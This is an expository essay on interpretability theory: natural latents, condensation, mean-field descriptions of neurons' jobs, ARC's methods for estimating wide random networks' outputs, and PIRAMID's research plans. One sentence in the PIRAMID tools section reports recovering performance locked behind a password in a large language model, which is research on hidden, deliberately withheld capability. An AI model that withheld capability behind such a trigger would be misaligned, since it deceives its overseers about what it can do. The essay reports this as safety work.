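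The magnet largely avoids the problem because its field is close to one of two widely separated values. Keeping only the sign of the field leaves a little dependence between the parts but removes nearly all the uncertainty about the summary. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* suggests that this is part of why minds and other systems use discrete codes, such as words and genes.

A theorem now supports such rounding in general. If any approximate natural latent exists, even one that involves extra randomness, then so does a deterministic one, with an error at most a constant factor larger. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof of this, but Harwood and Gillen's *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* identified a fatal flaw in it. In August 2026, Lorell published a new, computer-checked proof, with a constant of 1,771, in *Redux stochastic natural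 latent implies deterministic*.

Later proofs lowered the constant to 96 and extended the result to any number of parts. Harwood and Gillen's numerical searches had found ratios of only about 1.82, but the constant must be at least 1.948. In the magnet, rounding the field to its sign reduces the total error for the two halves from about 0.32 bits to about 0.045.

### Can one module reveal a layer's kernel?

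The neurons in a layer of a deep network are independent across training runs, given the kernel of the layer below. At infinite width, this kernel is the same in every run, so it is a natural latent only in the trivial sense that its value is known in advance. At finite width, the kernel varies between runs, and the question is how much of this variation we can infer from a few neurons.

In the untrained network with 1,000 neurons per layer, the kernel entry that sets the variance of the next layer's preactivations varies by about 4.5% between runs. Estimating that variance from a block of 100 neurons gives an error of about 14%, so the estimate explains only about 9% of the kernel's variation between runs. An estimate from the whole layer explains about half. The kernel's small deviations, like those of the magnet's field, therefore cannot be fully recovered even from all the neurons they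 affect.

Discrete differences between runs are much easier to identify. In the four-bit XOR circuit, any first-layer neuron is enough to determine which of the three pairings the run learned, and the neurons are independent given the pairing. The pairing is therefore an exact natural latent over single neurons.

Functional modules complicate this because, unlike random blocks of spins, each one carries information that the others lack. In the layer with two such circuits, observing the first circuit reveals its own pairing but nothing about the second's, so 1.58 bits of a summary that contains both pairings remain unknown. A natural latent over modules can include only what they have in common.

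One candidate is the marginal value of norm, from Vaintrob's conjecture about circuits that compete for weight norm. In the toy version, where a circuit with squared norm $n$ has a loss of $1/n$, an observer who finds one circuit at 2 units can infer that the marginal value is 0.25 throughout the network, much as one thermometer gives the temperature of a room. This inference requires knowing how difficult the circuit's task is. If the loss is $c/n$, where $c$ could be anything from 0.5 to 2, the marginal value could be anything from 0.125 to 0.5, and the observer would need to inspect several circuits.

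### Several summaries instead of one

Wentworth and Lorell's theory of natural latents assumes that the observers already agree on how to divide the system into parts. In the magnet, this choice affects whether the parts are independent given a shared summary. A good choice can make them nearly independent even where mean-field theory fails. In the two-dimensional Ising model, neighbouring spins remain dependent given the magnetisation, but at low temperature, large blocks that are far apart are nearly independent given the sign of the magnetisation.

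Less depends on the division in Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, because it allows a separate hidden variable for every subset of the observed variables. Gillen and Chiang (2026) explain how the theory scores a model in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*. For any set of observed variables, we add up the entropies of the hidden variables that contribute to at least one of them, each conditional on the hidden variables above it. We then compare the total with the entropy of the observed variables in the set. The total can't be smaller than that entropy, and the condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every set.

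The layer with two XOR circuits has a perfect condensation. Each circuit's pairing is a hidden variable with 1.58 bits of entropy that contributes to every neuron in that circuit. Given the pairing, each neuron has one of four jobs, which adds 2 bits. The hidden variables for one neuron total 3.58 bits, which is exactly the entropy of a neuron that can read any of six pairs of bits and compute either OR or AND. A single summary containing both pairings would raise the total to 5.17 bits, because it includes the other circuit's pairing, which is irrelevant to this neuron.

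Gillen and Chiang prove that natural latents and condensations are closely related. A natural latent gives a condensation with one variable shared by all the parts, though the error may double. Conversely, for any subset of the observations, an approximate condensation gives a natural latent in the weaker sense that it can be recovered from all the parts but one. If the subset has no further shared structure inside it, the condensation gives a natural latent in the stronger sense. So a natural latent describes what a whole group has in common, and a condensation can also describe modules within modules.

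Condensation has its own agreement theorem. If two models are perfect condensations of the same data, then each hidden variable in one, together with the variables above it in the hierarchy, determines its counterpart in the other. But as Demski (2026) points out in *Condensation & Relevance*, both theories derive agreement about abstract concepts from agreement about a few observed variables that are taken as given, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

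In a perfect condensation, each observation alone must reveal every hidden variable that contributes to it, a requirement as fragile as exact redundancy. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) proposes a looser version, in which a hidden variable only has to be recoverable from enough of the observations it affects. In one example, the hidden variables are the biases of many dice, and each observation is the sum of two rolls. Many sums together determine the biases, though no single sum determines any of them.

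This version works best when large and small structures differ clearly in size. Eisenstat describes a picture of a tree, with one variable for its overall shape and others for its branches. If the branches are almost as large as the tree, recovering the overall shape requires looking at the branches too, and the variables become hard to separate. A magnet near its critical temperature has islands within islands at every scale, so it is one of the main unsolved cases. For a simpler case, the path of a random walk, Eisenstat expects a looser correspondence, in which a few variables in one description determine each variable in the other. Whether this extends to the critical magnet is an open question.

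### Latents in the network and latents in the world

The pairing in the XOR circuit is specific to one training run, because the task treats all four bits alike. It is a natural latent over the network's parts, but it doesn't correspond to any concept about the world. Conversely, the colour of a bicycle is redundant over patches of a photograph, but a network might represent it in a single neuron, and the other neurons would then not reveal it.

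A concept about the world also varies from input to input, while most mean-field theorems concern variation between training runs. We can use mean-field theory to calculate the distribution of weights that results from any distribution of data, but the theory doesn't explain which concepts the data contain.

The theorem about mediators partly links the shared summary to natural abstractions. Let $X_1$ be the first half of a document and $X_2$ the second, and let $Z$ be the internal state of a recurrent network after it has read the first half. If $Z$ preserves everything in $X_1$ that helps predict $X_2$, then $Z$ mediates between the halves, so it must determine anything that can be worked out from either half alone, such as the document's language. The mediation error is at most the network's excess loss, which is how much worse it predicts the second half than the best possible predictor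 given the first half.

This excess adds up over the whole second half. At 0.01 bits per word, it reaches 5 bits over 500 words, and the theorem guarantees nothing about a one-bit concept. Over 20 words the excess is only 0.2 bits, but those 20 words must be enough to reveal the concept. Even when the bound is tight, the network may represent the concept in a form that is hard to decode.

To connect the concept to the network's parts, we would also need evidence that each part carries it and that the parts are independent across inputs once we know it. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) relates layers of hidden causes in the data to redundancy in the trained model, where several components can make the same prediction. This link could explain why many parts of a network might carry world concepts at once, but the paper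 doesn't show that the parts become independent given those concepts.

Other researchers try to identify hidden concepts from differences between kinds of data instead of from redundancy. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) prove that this is possible if the classes in the data are diverse enough. Their proof doesn't assume a particular type of concept or a particular way that concepts produce the data. When the diversity condition holds only partly, they show that some of the concepts can still be identified. These results also concern the world that produces the data, so they don't establish how a concept relates to the parts of a network either.

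### When similar predictions lead to different concepts

The translation theorem assumes that both observers make exactly the same predictions. Two networks trained on slightly different data will not, and small differences can matter a great deal. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample in which a channel receives a million random bits and outputs another million.

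Alice is almost certain that the output copies the million-bit input, but gives a probability of $2^{-50}$ to the two being unrelated. Bob is almost certain that they are unrelated, and gives a probability of $2^{-50}$ to a copy. The relative entropy between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. However, the input is an approximate natural latent for Alice, while a constant is an approximate natural latent for Bob, with an error of about a billionth of a bit, so their concepts differ by a million bits.

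One reply in the discussion of the counterexample is that the theory should allow this. Fifty bits is strong evidence, and a short scientific paper can change how its readers divide up a subject. Physical systems behave similarly at a phase transition. When the coupling of a large magnet rises slightly above 1, its magnetisation takes on a definite sign.

The post also offers a partial fix, which constructs a particular latent by redrawing each part at random, given all the others. If two observers' predictions are close, their latents' implications for the parts are also close. The bound on the difference grows with the number of parts, so it is more useful for a few large blocks than for thousands of neurons.

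As a further safeguard, one can test the latent under different mixtures of the possibilities. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* shows that a latent that remains natural when the mixture's weights change is also approximately natural for each component. In the channel example, a constant fails this test once Bob gives substantial weight to the possibility of a copy. For a network, one could vary the proportions of code, fiction and other text in the test data and check whether the same summary still makes the parts independent.

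## What would such structure give to interpretability?

Suppose a layer contains 20 modules, each of which can be in any of 10 states. An interpreter who wants to know how often each combination of states occurs needs $10^{20}$ probabilities. If the modules are independent across inputs given a summary that takes one of five values, such as the kind of text a language model is reading, the interpreter needs only five probabilities for the summary and ten per module for each value of the summary, or 1,005 in total.

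The interpreter would explain the summary once, explain each module for each value of the summary, and combine the results. Log-probabilities add up, and so do the modules' contributions if the output is a sum. If a later layer computes something else from the modules, such as their XOR, the interpreter also has to explain that step. The method saves work only if the summary is easy to explain. If the summary were made of five million kernel entries, most of the difficulty would shift to explaining the summary.

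### Errors that come from combining the modules

Let $P$ be the true distribution of the summary $S$ and the modules $G_1,\dots,G_K$, and let $Q$ be the interpreter's combined explanation. The relative entropy $D$ between them splits exactly:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=D(P_S\,\|\,Q_S)+\sum_{k}D(P_{G_k|S}\,\|\,Q_{G_k|S})+\mathrm{TC}(G_1,\dots,G_K\mid S)$$

The first term is the error about the summary, the sum adds up the errors about individual modules, and the total correlation is the dependence left between modules. Studying the modules more closely can reduce the sum to zero, but it doesn't change the total correlation. To reduce the total correlation, the interpreter has to enlarge the summary or merge the modules that depend on each other.

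Even a small remainder can matter for rare events. Suppose the output is the sum of the contributions of 100 modules. Given the summary, the contributions are jointly Gaussian with variance 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.01. The explanation predicts an output variance of 100, but the true variance is $100+100\cdot99\cdot0.01=199$. The table shows the chance that the output exceeds its mean by more than four predicted standard deviations.

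| Number of modules | Total correlation | Predicted chance | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 bits | 0.003% | 0.23% |
| 1,000 | 5.5 bits | 0.003% | 11% |

The predicted mean is correct in both rows because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, whether or not the parts are independent. An explanation can therefore be right about average behaviour but wrong by a factor of 70 about an unusual output.

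This calculation assumed that all pairs have correlations of the same sign. If the signs are random, the covariances mostly cancel, and the variance for 100 modules typically changes by only about 1.4%. Interference between superposed features may mostly cancel in this way. *A tale of three theories*, Vaintrob's post on the sparse denoising network, calls irreducible noise good news for interpretability, because physical systems with such noise often have more independence between structures at different scales. Training can also make the parts compensate for one another, as the neurons of the hand-solvable network do across runs, and presuming independence then overstates the variance of the output.

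### From neurons to jobs

Mean-field theory also changes what an interpreter has to explain. In *Generalization and infinite width*, Vaintrob argues that the task shifts from explaining neurons to explaining fields, the quantities that neurons collectively produce and respond to. Jobs are an informal version of the same idea. If each hidden layer of the four-bit XOR circuit has 1,000 neurons, a million weights connect the two layers. A description in terms of jobs needs only eight weights, from the four jobs in the first layer to the two in the second, and six fractions for the share of neurons in each job. Doubling the width quadruples the number of weights between neurons, but the description in terms of jobs stays the same size.

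An explanation in terms of jobs could carry over from one network to another, which an explanation of neuron 17 cannot do. Vaintrob takes the theorem he proved with Hänni to imply that any task a network can learn has, in some sense, a mechanism that doesn't depend on width. He adds that the activation function, the weighting of the layers and the training method can all change the mechanism. In modular addition, for example, the infinite-width theory and ordinary trained networks both use waves, but Vaintrob and Greenspan note that they may combine them in two different, though related, ways.

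### One network and the average network

A table of jobs describes what training tends to produce. An interpreter can't learn from it which neurons in a particular network have which job, or how that network differs from the average one. A network with random weights is an example of how much the table can leave out.

Suppose a network has one wide hidden layer of ReLU neurons, $n$ inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian, and independent Gaussian weights of variance $2/n$ in both layers. By symmetry, the average output over all such networks is zero. But in a single network, an output's average over inputs is typically about 0.8 away from zero. Each hidden neuron has an average activation of about 0.56, so the output's average is about 0.56 times the sum of its incoming weights. The independence of the weights explains why 0.8 is a typical size, but we have to add up a particular network's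 weights to learn whether its average is 0.8 or $-0.3$.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) stress that they fix the weights and average over inputs, whereas most theory of wide random networks fixes the input and averages over weights. The two problems overlap somewhat in wide trained networks, because collective quantities such as kernels take nearly the same value in every training run. A theory that averages over runs can therefore predict those quantities for a particular network, but not the details that vary between runs.

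### Presuming independence until a dependence is known

Wu and colleagues work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that looks for ways to predict a network's behaviour from its weights. Their method assumes that quantities are independent, then corrects the estimate for each dependence it tracks.

Three fair coin tosses illustrate the idea. Let event $A$ be that coins 1 and 2 both land heads, and event $B$ that coins 1 and 3 both do. Each has probability $1/4$. If we treat them as independent, the probability that at least one happens is $1/4+1/4-1/16=7/16$. But both events use coin 1, so they happen together with probability $1/8$ instead of $1/16$. The difference, $1/16$, is their covariance, and subtracting it from $7/16$ gives the exact probability, $3/8$.

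For a network, the simplest useful version tracks means and covariances:

1. Start with the means and covariances of the inputs.

2. Pass them through the weights. If $z_i=\sum_j W_{ij}h_j$, then
$$\mathbb{E}[z_i]=\sum_j W_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}[h_j],\qquad \mathrm{Cov}[z_i,z_k]=\sum_{j,l}W_{ij}W_{kl}\,\mathrm{Cov}[h_j,h_l]$$
This step is exact.

3. Pass them through the activation function $\phi$, treating the preactivations as Gaussian. The covariance of two activations is then
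$$\mathrm{Cov}[\phi(z_i),\phi(z_k)]=\sum_{r\ge1}\frac{1}{r!}\,c_r^{(i)}c_r^{(k)}\,\mathrm{Cov}[z_i,z_k]^r$$
where the numbers $c_r^{(i)}$ depend only on $\phi$ and on the mean and variance of $z_i$.

4. Repeat for each layer and read off the mean of the output.

For two ReLU neurons whose preactivations have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance $c$, the first two terms in step 3 are $0.25c+0.080c^2$. At $c=0.1$ they give 0.0258, which is correct to four decimal places. In a wide random network, two different neurons have a covariance across inputs of about $1/\sqrt n$, so a few terms are enough. But a neuron's covariance with itself, which is its variance, doesn't shrink with width, and the same two terms give 0.330 for it instead of 0.341. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances separately. When they left out this correction and a related one, the error of the final estimate stopped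 shrinking as the network got wider.

Including covariances can change an estimate a lot. Suppose two ReLU neurons have preactivations with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and a ReLU neuron in the next layer receives the difference of their activations. Assuming the two are independent, the third neuron's estimated average activation is 0.33. Including the covariance lowers the estimate to 0.25, and the true value is 0.20. The remaining error arises because the difference of two ReLU activations isn't Gaussian. In a wide layer, each neuron adds up many activations, so the sum is closer to Gaussian. Wu and colleagues can also track higher cumulants, which measure the remaining deviations from a Gaussian, including dependence among three or more neurons.

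With cumulants up to order $K$, the mean squared error shrinks like $1/n^K$. In random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. Depth makes the problem harder, and with eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to order four did worse than sampling. The proofs cover polynomial activation functions and treat the depth as fixed.

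### Where trained weights break the presumption

Random weights rarely produce a group of neurons with a strong dependence that doesn't show up in any pair, but training can. The layer built from ten coins has this kind of dependence. The two-coin version has three units, and all three are $+1$ with probability $1/4$, rather than the $1/8$ expected if they were independent. A neuron that fires only when all three are $+1$ fires twice as often as independence would predict. A layer of 1,000 neurons contains about 166 million groups of three, and means and covariances don't show which of them matter.

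The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to handling trained networks. It suggests giving the algorithm "advice" that identifies the important higher-order dependences, and updating the advice at every training step. The advice might be a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like random draws. A table of jobs would be an example, because the weights are random again once we know the jobs. The Center doubts that the approach works in its simplest form. If a network began by scrambling its weights through a function that is hard to invert, an interpreter might need a short description of the result instead of the weights.

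Experiments on training are at an early stage. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random weights.

*Returning to ARC* (2026), a statement by the organisation's executive director, describes the plan as two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The other is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, to which the director gives less than even odds. The director puts the chance of achieving the most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

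### Discarding detail with a guarantee

Physicists use renormalisation to remove fine detail from a description step by step while preserving its large-scale predictions. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting renormalisation to neural networks.

A chain of spins, each coupled to its two neighbours with strength 1, shows how a step works. If we fix every second spin, each of the others depends only on its two fixed neighbours, so the others are exactly independent of one another. Averaging over them leaves a shorter chain of the same kind with a coupling of 0.66, and further steps give 0.35 and 0.11. At each step, the spins that remain are the shared summary for the ones removed. Greenspan and colleagues call the general property hierarchical conditional independence.

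The same procedure is less helpful on a two-dimensional grid. The removed spins are still independent given the others, but the new description couples spins that were not neighbours before. Greenspan and colleagues note that cutting off these long-range couplings makes the description inexact. So conditional independence at each step isn't enough, because the summary also has to stay simple.

In a network, the coarse variables might be the leading directions of a kernel, or features found by an interpretability tool. Greenspan and colleagues would like a guarantee that, once the coarse variables are fixed, changing only the discarded directions cannot alter a chosen behaviour by more than some $\epsilon$. They would prefer a strict bound, but think a probabilistic one is reasonably achievable. Conditional independence alone guarantees neither, since a discarded part can be independent of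 the others and still have a large effect. Worst cases can also be much worse than typical ones, as Bushnaq and colleagues found when they searched for harmful removals.

The agenda does not assume that networks are renormalisable in the physicists' strict sense, and its rigorous guarantees are expected to come first in toy models. For larger networks, it proposes disturbing only the discarded directions and measuring how much the behaviour changes.

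### Plans for testing the idea

Principles of Intelligence, where Vaintrob and Greenspan work, launched a research division called PIRAMID in July 2026. According to *Introducing PIRAMID*, it has teams for learning theory, interpretability tools and models of data. Its theorists think individual weights are too irregular to reason about and overall loss is too coarse, so they look for aggregate statistics in between. PIRAMID is part of a wider programme that, according to *Statistical physics for ambitious interpretability* (2026), aims for high-confidence statistical guarantees about models.

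*PIRAMID progress and plans* (2026) proposes testing whether aggregate statistics can reveal the jobs of a network's parts. Researchers would train a network to carry out a known Boolean circuit or arithmetic procedure, then try to recover the gates and their connections from those statistics. The team is also building a theory that includes the covariance between neurons, so it would not have to assume that their remaining dependence is negligible.

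The tools team studied the empirical neural tangent kernel, a table that measures how much a small training step on one input would change the output on another. In a network trained on modular addition, the table's leading directions matched the known waves. Removing the corresponding directions from the weights lowered accuracy far more than a random removal of the same size. Another of the team's tools searches for small weight changes with large effects. Using fewer than 64 prompts, it recovered 85% of the performance locked behind a password in a 70-billion-parameter language model. These results show that the tools find directions that matter, but the experiments didn't measure whether those directions are independent given a summary.

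### The objection about data

Mean-field equations take the data distribution as given and return a set of kernels. Shuffling the labels on a set of correctly labelled photographs changes the kernels, but the equations don't explain why photographs contain edges or why texts follow a grammar. Critics infer that the theory can explain learning in general but reveals little about what a particular network has learned. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shapes models, quotes the interpretability researcher Chris Olah's view that understanding a model has to imply understanding its data.

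One reply is that the solution of the equations depends on the details of the data and can reveal a mechanism that nobody put in. Vaintrob and Greenspan point out that, in modular addition, the waves follow from the theory. Researchers could have found the mechanism this way even if nobody had reverse-engineered a trained network.

The theory also separates structured target functions from random ones. There are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ ways to assign 0 or 1 to every string of 20 bits. A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each can compute at most $2^{320{,}000}$ of these functions, a tiny fraction. Vaintrob and Hänni prove that a wide mean-field network learns efficiently only what some network of moderate size can compute, so this limit also applies to learning.

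These replies don't fully answer the objection. The addition table has a short formula and so much symmetry that the equations can be solved. Nobody has a comparable formula for language. Applied to a million texts, the theory would produce huge tables of similarities, and someone would still have to work out what the patterns mean. That would take a separate theory of the data, perhaps based on natural latents.

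PIRAMID's data team is building artificial datasets whose hidden variables are known and form a hierarchy. With such data, researchers can check whether a summary found inside a network corresponds to a variable that generated the inputs. The team trained a network on one of these datasets and found that linear predictors recovered the hidden variables better from the network's activations than from the raw inputs. The advantage was smaller for variables that describe larger branches of the hierarchy.

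### Rare behaviour in a few neurons

Averages can miss a behaviour that matters a great deal. Suppose 3 of a layer's 1,000 neurons respond only to a phrase that occurs in one text in a million, and that they determine the output when it does. If their activation is 1 on those texts and 0 otherwise, they add a pattern to the layer's kernel with an eigenvalue of

$$\frac{3}{1000}\times10^{-6}=3\times10^{-9}$$

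A summary that keeps only eigenvalues above 0.01 would discard this pattern. Lowering the cutoff far enough to keep it would allow more than 300 million other patterns. The omission would also be hard to detect from the loss. A squared error of 1 on every such text raises the average by one millionth, and a random sample of 100,000 texts has only about a 10% chance of containing even one. The theorem of Vaintrob and Hänni doesn't help here, because it concerns infinitely wide networks with bounded activations, and Vaintrob says the bound is there to exclude specialised neurons.

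Knowing a network's structure can let us estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling outputs directly. If a dangerous output requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a hundred, we can estimate each from a few thousand samples and multiply to get one in a million. But if the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a hundred, 10,000 times higher. So presuming independence is most useful for rare events, where a mistaken presumption also does the most harm.

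The presumption worked well in the random networks that Wu and colleagues studied. Their method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would take. But random networks have no specialised neurons, so this success may not carry over to networks that do. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center described earlier work in which methods that use a network's internals also beat naive sampling.

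PIRAMID is studying errors on individual test examples for a similar reason. Many failures occur near particular pockets of the training data, and an average over all examples hides them.

Vaintrob expects specialised neurons to need a separate analysis, so a complete explanation would probably combine a statistical summary of the redundant neurons with an individual account of each specialist. The weights can help identify the specialists. Under mean-field scaling, the three neurons in the example each need an outgoing weight of about 333 to produce an output of 1, while a typical neuron's outgoing weight is around 1. Listing the largest weights would therefore reveal these three neurons, even to an interpreter who had not seen the phrase. If many neurons with ordinary weights produced the same rare behaviour together, no single weight would stand out.
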